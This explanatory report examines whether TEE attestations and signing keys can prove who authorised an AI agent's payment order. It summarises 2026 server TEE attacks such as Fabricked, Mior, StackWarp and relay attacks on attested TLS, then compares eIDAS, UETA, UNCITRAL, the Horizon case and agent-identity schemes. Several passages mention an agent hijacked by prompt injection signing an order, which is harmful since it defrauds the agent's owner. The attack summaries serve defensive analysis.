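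| AMD's VLEK, a key tied to a cloud provider | AMD and the provider | Covers only AMD chips and is meant for cloud providers |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance, a shared registry | Members who inspect the machines | Each machine needs its own inspection, which is slow |

The certificate used in Sakurai's check shows only that an organisation registered the chip. It doesn't show that the machine is in an environment where physical attacks are infeasible, which Sakurai claims the check can confirm. If the organisation sells the server and forgets to revoke the certificate, the server will still be trusted as the organisation's when the buyer has it. Intel's endorsements can also be out of date, since Intel's tool makes them valid for five years by default. Resetting the machine gives it a new identifier and makes old endorsements useless, but the seller has to remember to reset it.

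All these schemes help most when the accused party doesn't control the building that houses the server. If the bookkeeper's operator rents a server from a large cloud provider, a signed location makes it much harder for the operator to forge the attestation. An endorsement gives the bookkeeper no added protection if the operator owns the server and signs the endorsement itself.

When the data centre is the accused party, most of the schemes rely on it to vouch for itself. Rezabek and colleagues openly treat the cloud provider as a disinterested third party, on the grounds that it would lose more in reputation and future business by tampering than it could gain. This argument is persuasive for a large provider and a payment of 8,400 euros, but less so for a small hosting company with few customers to lose, or for a trading agent with millions in its wallet. It also doesn't rule out tampering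 by a single dishonest employee, whose gains and losses differ from the company's.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance comes closest to an independent answer because its members are separate organisations. They witness in person that a provider controls a particular machine. But the alliance hasn't yet started its planned continuous monitoring, so if the provider's staff opened the server a week after the inspection, it might go unnoticed.

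A bank that won't rely on any one data centre could require two. The engineer at Ritual points out that running the same work with several independent operators improves integrity, since one honest operator can expose a false result. But language models' answers vary between runs, so the bank would do better to have runtimes in two companies' data centres check and sign each finished order than to compare separate runs. Neither company could then send a false order alone, although the bookkeeper's invoices would be exposed to both.

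### Hardware in 2026

Existing servers will keep this weakness as long as they are in use. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it couldn't change the memory encryption through a microcode update, which is how it fixes many other processor flaws.

Intel (2026) describes its current protections in *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing*, a technical paper from April. With a given key, the same data at the same address still produces the same encrypted output. The paper rates protection of confidentiality against physical attacks as "partial" and protection against an attacker who puts old data back into memory as "no". An optional mode adds some protection against altered data but doesn't improve either rating. Software can reduce the risk by varying what it writes each time, but this uses extra memory.

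Sakurai wrote in September 2026 that waiting for robust hardware fixes was "not realistic as of 2026". Flashbots has started the Trustless TEE Initiative to develop hardware that resists attacks by its own owner. One of its projects, due to take four years, is a signing chip that regenerates its key from tiny physical variations in the silicon instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy those variations.

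## Fabricked and relayed attestations: failures that need no physical access

TEE.fail requires someone to open the server. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published Fabricked, which gives a malicious host much the same power through software alone. It defeats SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines. Another group has shown that a client can receive a genuine attestation and still be talking to the wrong machine.

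### What Fabricked needs and what it yields

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) assumes an attacker who controls the hypervisor and the UEFI, the firmware that starts the machine. The attacker doesn't need physical access or code running inside the victim's virtual machine. The reported success rate is 100% (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*).

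The researchers demonstrated that a host could wait until a virtual machine had passed attestation, then turn on a debugging mode and read its memory without the software inside detecting it. They also demonstrated that a host could run an altered program and get an attestation for it that contained a trusted program's measurement.

A forger using TEE.fail has a copy of the attestation key and can use it on any computer. With Fabricked, the key stays in the chip, and the genuine chip signs a false report. TEE Anchor and the other location checks would accept this report, because the chip's identifier is correct and the machine is in the expected building. But the forger can produce such reports only on that machine, and only until somebody fixes it.

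The researchers told AMD about the flaw in August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), an advisory published on 14 April, describes a problem in "some Zen 5-based products", the generation on which the researchers had confirmed it. But AMD also released fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4:

| Server processors | Generation | AMD released the fix on |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 9005 | Zen 5 | 26 November 2025 |
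| EPYC 7003 | Zen 3 | 2 December 2025 |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | Zen 4 | 15 December 2025 |

These are the earliest possible dates for any server, because customers get the update from the server's manufacturer and the host then has to install it.

AMD rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10. The rating includes a loss of integrity but no loss of confidentiality, although the researchers could read protected memory. The rating is probably too low for an agent whose signing key is in that memory.

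### Why a software attack matters more in a dispute with the host

The bookkeeper would have to claim that somebody spent time with the open server to accuse the data centre's staff of using TEE.fail in the dispute over 8,400 euros. An investigator could check door records, camera footage and the server's downtime for signs of this. Fabricked doesn't require anyone to enter the building. The suspects are the people who install firmware and hypervisors as part of their job, and they could put the same altered firmware on many servers at once.

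AMD excludes physical attacks like TEE.fail but promises protection from the hypervisor and the UEFI, which it tells customers not to trust. A bank that used an attestation as evidence against the host was therefore relying on a protection AMD had offered. AMD has fixed the flaw, so an attestation from an updated machine can again count against this particular accusation.

As with TEE.fail, an operator could use Fabricked to fake its own attestation if it owned the server, but not if it only rented a virtual machine.

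If the data centre had read the runtime's private key from memory in October 2025, it could still sign payment orders with that key in 2026, on any computer, even after the firmware update. The bank would have to require a new key, generated after the update, and treat the old one as compromised.

### StackWarp, Staleus, DDRop, Skyfall and Mior

Researchers published several other attacks on server TEEs in 2026. The table shows the state of the fixes in early December.

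| Attack | Published | Who must be hostile | What is lost | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | January | Whoever controls the hypervisor of an AMD machine with hyperthreading on | Control of programs in the virtual machine, and private keys | Available for servers since July 2025 |
| Fabricked | April | Whoever controls the hypervisor and UEFI of an AMD machine | Secrecy and integrity of memory, reliable attestations | Available for servers since late 2025 |
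| Staleus | August | Whoever controls the hypervisor of an AMD machine | Secrecy and integrity of memory | AMD has issued an advisory |
| DDRop | September | A host with brief physical access to an Intel or AMD machine | Integrity of memory and, on Intel TDX, reliable attestations | The memory encryption lacks the check that would prevent it |
| Skyfall | November | Whoever controls the hypervisor of an AMD machine | Secrecy of some data, including keys | Microcode dated 12 August, platform firmware planned for November |
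| Mior | November | Whoever controls the hypervisor and UEFI of an AMD machine with a suitable device, such as a graphics card | Secrecy and integrity of memory, reliable attestations | Security firmware dated 12 August, platform firmware planned for December |

StackWarp affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 when two threads share a core. The attestation is accurate, because the right program loads and is measured correctly, but the host can then interfere with the program as it runs. Theobald (2026), in the CISPA research centre's announcement *StackWarp*, explains that an attacker could skip password checks or run their own code. The researchers also reconstructed a private key, according to SecurityWeek's *New ‘StackWarp’ Attack Threatens Confidential VMs on AMD Processors*. AMD rates the flaw as low severity, but a host using this attack could write an order itself and send it to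 the bank with a valid signature and an accurate measurement of the runtime.

The Staleus attack needs control of the hypervisor but not of the UEFI. More people in a data centre could therefore carry it out, since an employee who administers virtual machines may have no authority to change firmware. Schlüter and Shinde (2026) report in *Staleus* that the attack worked every time on the Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors they tested. AMD accepted that the attack falls within the scope of the protection it promises.

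Mior's results are the closest to Fabricked's. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers read and changed a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They also made a malicious virtual machine's attestation describe a harmless one. They tested a single Zen 5 processor and consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected. Fabricked's fix does not stop Mior, so a data centre that had promptly installed the fix could still forge attestations.

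Skyfall only reads data, but the researchers used it to recover a disk-encryption key from a virtual machine. They had modified the machine to make the key easier to catch, but they say a real attacker could use an existing technique instead.

DDRop does need physical access, but only once and briefly. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built the circuit board for the attack from parts costing $159. Once the board is installed, the rest is done in software. The researchers point out that somebody could install it while the server was in transit. A data centre could then truthfully say that none of its staff had opened the machine, though the attacker would still need control of the server's software.

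Fabricked, Staleus, Mior and a fourth attack, BreakFAST, all exploit the same feature of AMD's design. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* explains that software under the cloud provider's control can configure the connections between parts of the processor, and AMD's security processor depends on those connections. The configuration spans dozens of components, and the researchers behind the attacks believe nobody can test it exhaustively, so more flaws of this kind seem likely.

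The table lists no software-only attacks on Intel processors, but this is only weak evidence that they are safer. Staleus doesn't apply to Intel's design, but Schlüter and colleagues chose to study AMD partly because Intel's equivalent checks are proprietary and undocumented, which made them infeasible to analyse.

### A genuine attestation from the wrong machine

In a relay attack, the attestation is accurate but describes a different machine from the one the client is connected to. The client checks a legitimate server and then sends its data to the attacker's server.

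The problem arises in attested TLS, which adds an attestation to an encrypted connection. Many designs send the attestation during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two ends agree on their keys. The attestation has to include something that ties it to this particular connection. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, report a formal study of seven candidates:

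1. The random number that the client sends at the start of the TLS handshake
2. A separate random number that the client sends for the attestation
3. A value computed early in the handshake, called an early exporter
4. A public key belonging to the server
5. The second and third together
6. The second and fourth together
7. The second, third and fourth together

The researchers modelled each of the seven candidates in ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for attacks. They used the current version of TLS, with only the server proving its identity. They checked whether the attestation was tied to the secret the two ends had agreed on, to the keys protecting the rest of the handshake, and to the keys protecting the data sent afterwards. None of the candidates prevented relay attacks, which work in the model even when the hash function and key exchange are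 sound.

SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes the finding as a vulnerability to "diversion attacks". Sardar and colleagues use that name for a separate problem from their earlier work. In this study, they started with a version of the protocol with diversion attacks already fixed and found that relay attacks were still possible.

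The attacker first needs a private key from the genuine machine. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, a summary of one affected product's entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, says that getting the key takes either physical access or an advanced software attack. Sardar and colleagues add that poor random numbers could make a key predictable. Some Zen 5 processors had a flaw that could produce such numbers while reporting success, though the researchers don't claim that it exposed the keys of any attested TLS product.

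An attacker doesn't have to take a key out of the TEE on the machine the client wants to use. Suppose the bank wants to deal with a runtime in a carefully run data centre. A key taken from the same runtime on a neglected server could be enough to deceive the bank, because the measurement would be the same. One badly maintained machine can therefore weaken the evidence for all the others that run the same software.

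In the bank's original chain of evidence, the attestation contained a random number from the bank and a hash of the runtime's public key, as in the sixth candidate. But the bank also expected the runtime to sign each payment order with the attested key, so an order from an attacker who had only a separate connection key would fail the signature check. This is a good reason to sign the orders themselves instead of trusting whatever arrives over an attested connection. Signing them helps less if both keys are in the same memory, because an attack that exposes one may well expose the other.

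Checking the chip's identifier, as TEE Anchor does, would also expose the neglected server. But participants in the standards debate have asked how a relying party would get the legitimate identifiers.

### What the vendors and the SEAT working group did

The catalogue entry, CVE-2026-33697, covers Cocos AI, a system for running AI work on confidential data. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-28509* (2026) lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on AMD and Intel hardware. Cocos AI's developers accepted the finding and issued an advisory in March 2026. *TLS and TEEs*, their account of the problem, lists three other affected systems: Meta's Private Processing, which handles WhatsApp data; Edgeless Systems' Contrast; and a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group.

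The replies varied. The consortium's prototype was archived in July. At the end of that month, Edgeless Systems published an advisory confirming that its attestation was susceptible to relay attacks. In September, Privasys, another vendor, moved two of its software libraries to attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues wrote that month that their analysis showed Contrast and Meta's system were still vulnerable.

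Meta's case shows how hard the problem is to spot. According to slides that Sardar (2026) presented in March, the security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system extensively, but without using formal methods. At the time, the system used the first of the seven candidates. By September, Meta's updated specification used the sixth, which also fails.

Sardar and colleagues compare the severity score of CVE-2026-33697, 7.5 out of 10, with 5.9 for Fabricked and no score for TEE.fail, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is shaky because the two scores come from different versions of the scoring system, and TEE.fail has no score because the manufacturers exclude physical attacks, not because it is harmless. An attacker might also use one of the lower-rated flaws to get the key that the relay requires. The formal result is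 stronger evidence than the scores.

The researchers' remedy is to tie the attestation to a secret that only the two ends of the finished connection share, which in practice means attesting after the handshake. A client can still check the server before sending anything confidential by asking for the attestation as soon as the connection opens.

The IETF's SEAT working group is developing a standard for attested TLS and, according to SC Media, is including formal verification in the work. An earlier proposal for attestation during the handshake was withdrawn in July 2026. Its successor keeps that attestation and adds a second one after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues accept that the second attestation may prevent relay attacks but argue that the first then adds complexity for no benefit. Several participants have asked what the combination would provide beyond attestation after the handshake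 alone.

Their paper is an individual submission to the IETF by people on one side of this argument, and its title makes clear which side. The underlying study passed peer review for the ESORICS 2026 security conference, and other IETF participants reproduced the results, some with models they built themselves.

### Reading an old attestation after a new flaw

Suppose the bank received the order for 8,400 euros on 10 February 2026, with an attestation from an EPYC 9005 server. The dispute reaches a court in December. By then Fabricked and Mior are public, and the bookkeeper argues that the data centre could have forged the attestation.

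The court first needs to know which firmware the server was running in February. AMD's attestations include version numbers, and AMD's advisory gives the lowest number that includes Fabricked's fix for each series of processors. If the bank kept the whole attestation, an expert can compare the two:

| Firmware shown in the February attestation | What the later findings mean for it |
|---|---|
| From before Fabricked's fix | The host could have forged it with Fabricked, and probably with Mior |
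| Includes Fabricked's fix | Fabricked no longer explains a forgery, but Mior might |
| Includes Mior's fix | Impossible in February, because AMD's firmware for Mior is dated 12 August |

The second row shows that an attestation can come into doubt even when a careful data centre had installed every available fix. In April, the attestation would have remained credible despite the news about Fabricked, but in November Mior put it in doubt. Updating the server afterwards can't repair the old attestation, because a new report describes only the machine's present state.

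If the bank had kept only an assurance level, as in Ganesan's design, nobody could tell the first two rows apart. The bank also needs to know when the chip signed the attestation. The bank's random number and an independent timestamp together place the signature within a short period, which an expert can compare with the release dates of the fixes.

The version number is only as trustworthy as the attestation key that signs it. On AMD's processors, that key depends on both a secret in the chip and the firmware version, so a machine running old firmware shouldn't be able to sign as if it were up to date. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts the root secret for these keys from an EPYC 7003 processor. Someone with that secret should be able to sign a report naming any version. For those processors, a recent version number is weak evidence unless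 there is another reason to believe the host had installed the update.

An attestation can also be accurate about one machine while the work happens on another. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) found that a cloud provider could make a third party wrongly believe that a virtual machine was running on secure, up-to-date firmware. The paper proposes small design changes that would let outsiders detect a move to a vulnerable machine. Without such a check, an attestation from the start of a session is weaker evidence about an order signed three weeks later than about one signed immediately.

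A bank can't protect itself just by following security advisories. AMD released the EPYC 9005 fix on 26 November 2025 but didn't publish the advisory, with the version number to look for, until 14 April 2026. For more than four months, a bank that updated its requirements only after advisories would have accepted vulnerable machines. The first fixes for StackWarp came about six months before publication, and those for Mior came three months before. The delay gives hosts time to install fixes before attackers learn about a flaw, but it also leaves many records from a period when the manufacturer knew of the flaw and the relying party didn't. Requiring the newest firmware soon after each release would shorten that period, but it would also reject honest hosts who are slow to update.

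None of this shows that anyone forged the February attestation. Mior was not published until nine months later, so a forger would have had to discover the attack independently or learn of it from someone who had. That is less likely than the use of a published attack, and a court could reasonably give the attestation some weight. A court would find it harder to give weight to an attestation from June 2026 that still showed firmware without the fix for Fabricked. By then the flaw was public and the fix was six months old, so the data centre would have to explain why it hadn't installed it.

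## Whom the law holds to a signature: statutes, the Horizon case and two schemes for agents

An expert can tell a court how reliable an old attestation is as evidence, but the court must still decide whose act the 8,400-euro order was and who loses if nobody can prove it. Existing law attributes the order to a person or an organisation, never to the agent. The rules differ in how much control that party must have had over the key.

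### "Sole control" in EU law

The European Union's 2014 eIDAS regulation separates signatures, which only human beings can make, from seals, which companies and other organisations use. An "advanced" signature must be uniquely linked to the signatory, be able to identify them, and reveal any later change to the data. The signatory must also be able, with a high level of confidence, to use the key under their "sole control". The conditions for an advanced seal are nearly identical, except that the organisation needs only "control" of the key.

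Seals fit agents better because they don't require sole control. Suppose the bookkeeper's own signing key is in a folder the agent can read. The agent or any malware on the machine can then sign without asking, so the bookkeeper could hardly claim sole control. Moving the key into a runtime helps only if the bookkeeper still decides when it signs. The regulation lets people sign remotely on a provider's machines if safeguards keep the key under the signatory's sole control. A runtime that signs anything within a mandate would have trouble meeting that condition, because it makes signatures the bookkeeper never sees.

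The same runtime could more easily hold the key for a company's seal. The regulation provides for companies using seals even on software and servers, so a company could reasonably seal whatever its payment software sends, as long as malware can't copy the key.

The burden of proof depends on the grade of signature. A court may not reject an electronic signature merely because it is electronic or of a lower grade, but national law decides the legal effect of most signatures. The exception is the "qualified" signature, which requires a certified signing device and a certificate from a supervised provider, and has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. For a qualified seal, a court must presume that the data are intact and come from the organisation named. If the operator's qualified seal were on the payment order, the operator would have to show that somebody else had used the key. Qualified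 timestamps carry a similar presumption, which would help the bank prove that an order existed before a theft.

A qualified signature is valid only if it met the sole-control condition at the time of signing, but software can't check whether the key had been stolen by then. It can check the certificate, which stays valid until the issuer publishes its revocation, up to 24 hours after receiving the request. In the earlier example, malware copied the company's key on 3 March and the company noticed on 20 March. An order that the thief signed on 10 March would pass the check, and the company would have to show that it had already lost control of the key.

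Certification is also limited to the hardware and system software that protect the key. It does not cover the application that shows people what they are signing, so the summary on the bookkeeper's screen could still be wrong.

Under the regulation, if a qualified provider of these services breaches its duties and somebody suffers a loss, the provider has to prove that it was not at fault. If the provider is unqualified, the person who suffered the loss has to prove fault, which is difficult if the provider has all the records.

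For a bank payment, the EU's Payment Services Directive of 2015 matters more than eIDAS. When a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank has to prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly. A record that someone used the customer's credentials isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. Business customers can give up this protection in their contract with the bank, so the bookkeeper's company would need to check whether its contract does this.

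### Whose act it is when software signs

American law puts less weight on control. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. Under section 9, reproduced in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 9*, a signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". Anyone can prove this in any way, including by showing how well a security procedure worked.

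The Act's drafters regarded software as a tool of the person using it. If a company programs its computer to reorder stock, the order is the company's act. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7009. Attribution and effect of electronic record and signature* makes this explicit by including acts of "the person's electronic agent" among those attributed to the person. Section 14 of the uniform act goes further and allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no human knew about it. The drafters explained that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. A court therefore doesn't need intent non-repudiation to enforce an agent's purchase.

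Under UETA, whether the agent or its runtime holds the key makes no difference to attribution, but it does affect the proof. The bank first has to show that the order came from the company's side, and the drafters noted that a security procedure may be necessary to answer a claim that a hacker intervened. A weak procedure still counts as evidence but carries less weight. Once the bank has established whose signature it is, the company has to prove fraud, forgery or some other reason not to be bound. A readable key weakens the bank's case because so many other people could have copied it.

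If a thief signed the order on another computer, it was not the company's act. A hijacked agent is a harder case because the company's own tool sent the order, but on a criminal's instructions. The bank could argue that the company chose the tool, and the company could plead fraud. The drafters were thinking of software that followed its programming, and their examples don't settle the dispute.

UETA's rule on mistakes also protects people less when they use an agent. Suppose a shopper types "20" instead of "2" while buying tickets from a seller's automated system, and the system offers no chance to correct the error. The shopper can undo the purchase by promptly reporting the mistake and returning the tickets unused. But the rule covers only human errors. If the shopper's agent makes the same error, the shopper has to rely on the contract and the ordinary law of mistake.

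The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) wrote its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* with AI in mind. The UN Information Service (2024) announced its adoption in July of that year, and the General Assembly passed a resolution on it in December. The model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action is. If they haven't agreed on one, it is the act of whoever "uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected outcome is not enough by itself to avoid attribution.

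The purchase of two back-row concert tickets in the earlier example would count as the user's, even if the seats surprised them. It would probably still count as theirs if a web page had hijacked the agent. The default rule doesn't cover a thief who signs from another computer, because the user's automated system hasn't done anything. But if the parties agreed that every valid signature counts, the user may have accepted the risk of theft. Such agreements may become more common, because Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for businesses, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*.

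| Rule | Key the agent can read | Key the runtime keeps | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| eIDAS, a person's advanced signature | Probably fails the sole-control test | Passes only if the person still controls each use | Mostly a matter for national law |
| eIDAS, an organisation's advanced seal | Doubtful, because malware could copy it | Probably passes if the organisation controls the runtime | The organisation must disprove the origin of a qualified seal; otherwise national law decides |
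| UETA | Attributable if the person's agent signed | The same | The relying party proves whose act it was, then the other side proves fraud or forgery |
| UNCITRAL Article 7 | Attributable to the system's user | The same | No rule in the article, though an agreed procedure could set one |

### The Horizon case

The burden of proof matters most when one side keeps the records. From 1999, Britain's Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in thousands of branches. Subpostmasters ran most of these branches as independent businesses, and the Post Office demanded that they repay any shortfalls shown in Horizon. By 2015 the authorities, usually the Post Office, had prosecuted more than 900 people based on Horizon's figures. Many of the accused insisted that the money had never been missing.

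Alan Bates and more than 500 others sued, and in December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser gave the Horizon Issues judgment. He found that Fujitsu's staff had been able to insert, edit and delete transaction data in branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. In the version of Horizon used until 2010, they could insert a transaction at the branch's own counter, so it looked like the subpostmaster's work. The Post Office had denied for years that this was possible. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that it was, and Fujitsu's witnesses had to correct their evidence.

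The judge also found that bugs had caused false shortfalls on many occasions. He called the original system "not remotely robust" and its 2010 replacement only slightly better. A version introduced in 2017 was far more reliable.

An earlier judgment in the same litigation dealt with the statements of branch accounts that subpostmasters had to complete and sign at the end of each trading period before they could carry on trading. The Post Office argued that a signed statement was a settled account, which the subpostmaster would have to disprove. The judge rejected this argument where the subpostmaster had disputed the shortfall. The signature was poor evidence that subpostmasters agreed with the statement, because the system had generated it and they had to sign it to stay open.

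The criminal courts had made it easy to rely on Horizon. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who used a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, which many lawyers considered impractical, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence otherwise. A subpostmaster had almost no way to find such evidence, because Fujitsu held the fault reports and detailed transaction records.

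The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change the presumption in criminal cases. It suggested that any change leave out routine material such as text messages and breathalyser readings. The review did not cover civil disputes like the one over 8,400 euros.

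An operator that can sign in its user's name is in much the same position as Fujitsu was. A hash chain would have exposed later changes to Horizon's records, but not a false transaction inserted while the system was running or a wrong total caused by a bug. The claimants' case depended heavily on Fujitsu's internal records of known errors. In a dispute about an agent, the bookkeeper should therefore ask for the operator's fault reports and a list of everyone who could use the key, as well as the signed log.

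### From an action to an agent to a person in China

China has built a national system that lets the state trace an agent to its owner without revealing the owner's name to the services the agent uses. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe the system as it stood in July, before a public launch planned for the third quarter. They work for the organisations that built and run it, and the lead author's company holds shares in the joint venture that operates it. The paper reports no results from actual use.

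The system works like this:

1. A person proves their identity once to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security, with checks that include a face scan. The service sends a reference number to the State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under the state planning agency. SIC never receives the name.
2. The person installs SIC's connector on their own computer, phone or cloud server and links an agent to it. SIC registers the agent's public key and issues a credential showing that a verified person stands behind the agent.
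3. When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it presents a fresh proof based on the credential. The service checks the proof and keeps it. The agent can also sign individual actions with its private key.
4. If there is a complaint, a legal authority can compel SIC to hand over the reference number for that agent. It can then compel the ministry to turn the number into a name.

The stored proof links the action to the agent, and the two official disclosures link the agent to a person. He and colleagues call this "split-knowledge binding" because the ministry has a record of who the person is but not of their agents, while SIC has a record of the agents but not the person's name. Someone who broke into one database would get only half of the connection. For companies, the system checks the business register instead, since their identities are mostly public.

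He and colleagues claim that nobody can frame a person for an agent's action that the person did not authorise. They argue that an outsider can't create a false link, because the link depends on a real identity check and a credential from SIC. They also argue that nobody can attribute a signature to an agent whose key didn't make it.

This claim is too broad. It holds against an outsider who tries to forge the link, but that is a much smaller part of the problem. The private key stays with the agent on its owner's machine, and the paper's threat model excludes theft of that key or a break-in on the machine. A thief with the key and the credential could presumably produce valid proofs, and the trace would lead to the victim. If a prompt injection hijacked the agent, the agent would sign with its own key, and the trace would again lead to somebody who hadn't authorised the action.

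The Horizon case also raises the question of who else can write to the register. A dishonest employee at SIC might be able to record their own key under somebody else's reference number. The paper describes precautions against an attacker who substitutes a key while the person is linking an agent, but the main evidence of whose key it is would still be SIC's own database.

A trace can also be technically correct and still reach the wrong person. Someone trying to avoid responsibility can pay or coerce another person to pass the identity check. He and colleagues expect a black market in verified identities, as has happened under other real-name rules. One check can link any number of agents, so a single recruit could cover a whole fleet. Subagents can also share their parent's key, and then the evidence can't show which of them acted.

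As He and colleagues also admit, the two agencies are separated only by law and organisation, and no technical control stops a state authority from improperly compelling both. They concede that a cryptographic design requiring several parties to cooperate would resist abuse better. They chose the weaker design because it uses the ministry's existing anonymous login service, which they would otherwise have had to rebuild.

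The system could still help a victim of key theft. Services check a new proof with each call, so a cancelled credential stops working at the next call that requires a proof. SIC can cut off all of a person's agents this way without learning who the person is, but only when an authorised government agency asks. The paper leaves open which agencies may ask and how somebody could appeal.

### A company for AI systems to run

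*How to Count AIs* proposes a new legal form called the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. The law would recognise an act as the A-corp's only if the act carried the company's digital credential.

When an A-corp is set up, an AI system receives a master key that lets it do anything the company may lawfully do. It can issue tokens with narrower powers to other AI systems. In the paper's example, one copy of an assistant may view network settings but not change them, while another may spend up to $100. A public registry would store the A-corp's public keys and could list what each token permits. A bank could then check the agent's authority as well as its signature.

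If the bookkeeper's company had paid invoices through an A-corp, with a token limited to 5,000 euros, the bank would have refused the order for 8,400 euros. With a limit of 10,000 euros, the hijacked agent's order would have gone through and the A-corp would have had to bear the loss. It could not argue that the agent had exceeded its authority, because the law would not recognise the agent as separate from the A-corp.

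A stolen credential has the same effect. Under the paper's rule, once the system shows that the A-corp has acted, "that is the end of the story". A thief could spend up to the limit of a stolen token, or take everything with the master key. UETA lets an owner prove forgery, but this rule seems to exclude that defence.

According to the paper, the AI systems in charge will guard their keys carefully, because losing the A-corp's money would stop them from achieving their goals. This incentive discourages them from handing out powers carelessly, but it doesn't protect against malware they can't detect. As described, the master key is also held by an agent, but the paper leaves the technical details open, so a signer like Ganesan's could hold it instead.

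The human owner would normally lose no more than their investment. Courts could reach the owner's other assets if the owner had given the A-corp too little money, mixed its funds with their own or used it for fraud. An owner who ordered a wrongful act would be directly liable for it. Limited liability is fairer to the owner of a hijacked agent than unlimited responsibility for everything signed with the key, but it is worse for the victim if the A-corp has little money and the owner did nothing wrong.

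Under the rule, the bank does not have to find out which copy of which model acted, but the Horizon case is a strong argument against treating a system's record as final. If a host used a flaw like Fabricked to sign as the A-corp, the A-corp would be bound by an act that none of its AI systems had performed. The proposal would be safer if the registry's record were a presumption that the A-corp could rebut.

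The paper proposes eventually making registration compulsory for agents that take significant actions in public. Businesses would also have to check credentials, and those that didn't might share liability for the harm.

### What attribution reveals about the person behind the agent

Flanagan accepts that liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent, but she objects in her December 2026 post that identification can expose the person using the agent. That person may have a disability that makes websites hard to use, or be looking for new work without telling their current clients. An agent's requests can reveal more than ordinary browsing because they may include the person's goals and constraints. Her example is a traveller who needs a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A visit to an airline's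 website would reveal very little of this.

She is particularly worried about identifiers that let different services combine their data. The A-corp proposal does little to address this worry. It requires public disclosure of who owns each A-corp. It also suggests that a shop need not learn the owner's identity in an ordinary purchase, much as with card payments now, but this gives the owner little privacy if the shop can look them up in a public register.

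Split knowledge addresses part of the objection. In the Chinese system, the airline would learn that a verified person owned the agent, but not who, so it couldn't sell the name or lose it in a data breach. But each agent has a public identifier that stays the same everywhere, so an airline, a clinic and a recruiter could still combine their records of one agent. Those records might then reveal who the person is, as He and colleagues acknowledge. A person could make this harder by using separate agents for travel, health and work, since the proofs don't reveal that the agents have the same owner.

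SIC could still link all of them because they share one reference number. It would have a profile of everything the person's agents were registered to do, but no name until the ministry supplied one. Giving each agent a different number would prevent this but complicate tracing and cancellation.

People harmed by an anonymous agent, such as a small trader it has defrauded, can't find out whom to sue unless they persuade the authorities to begin a trace. He and colleagues defend this restriction as necessary for privacy, since any method that let victims identify an agent's owner would also help prying service operators and colluding apps to do so.

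Dividing the knowledge between two agencies also makes mistaken or improper traces hard to discover. Each agency may log its own disclosure, but nobody can currently combine the two logs to see who was identified and why. The system doesn't notify the person traced, either. Somebody wrongly traced after a key theft might learn of it only when the police arrived, and would then need records from both agencies to contest it. He and colleagues suggest an independent body with the power to demand both logs, but the system they built doesn't include one.
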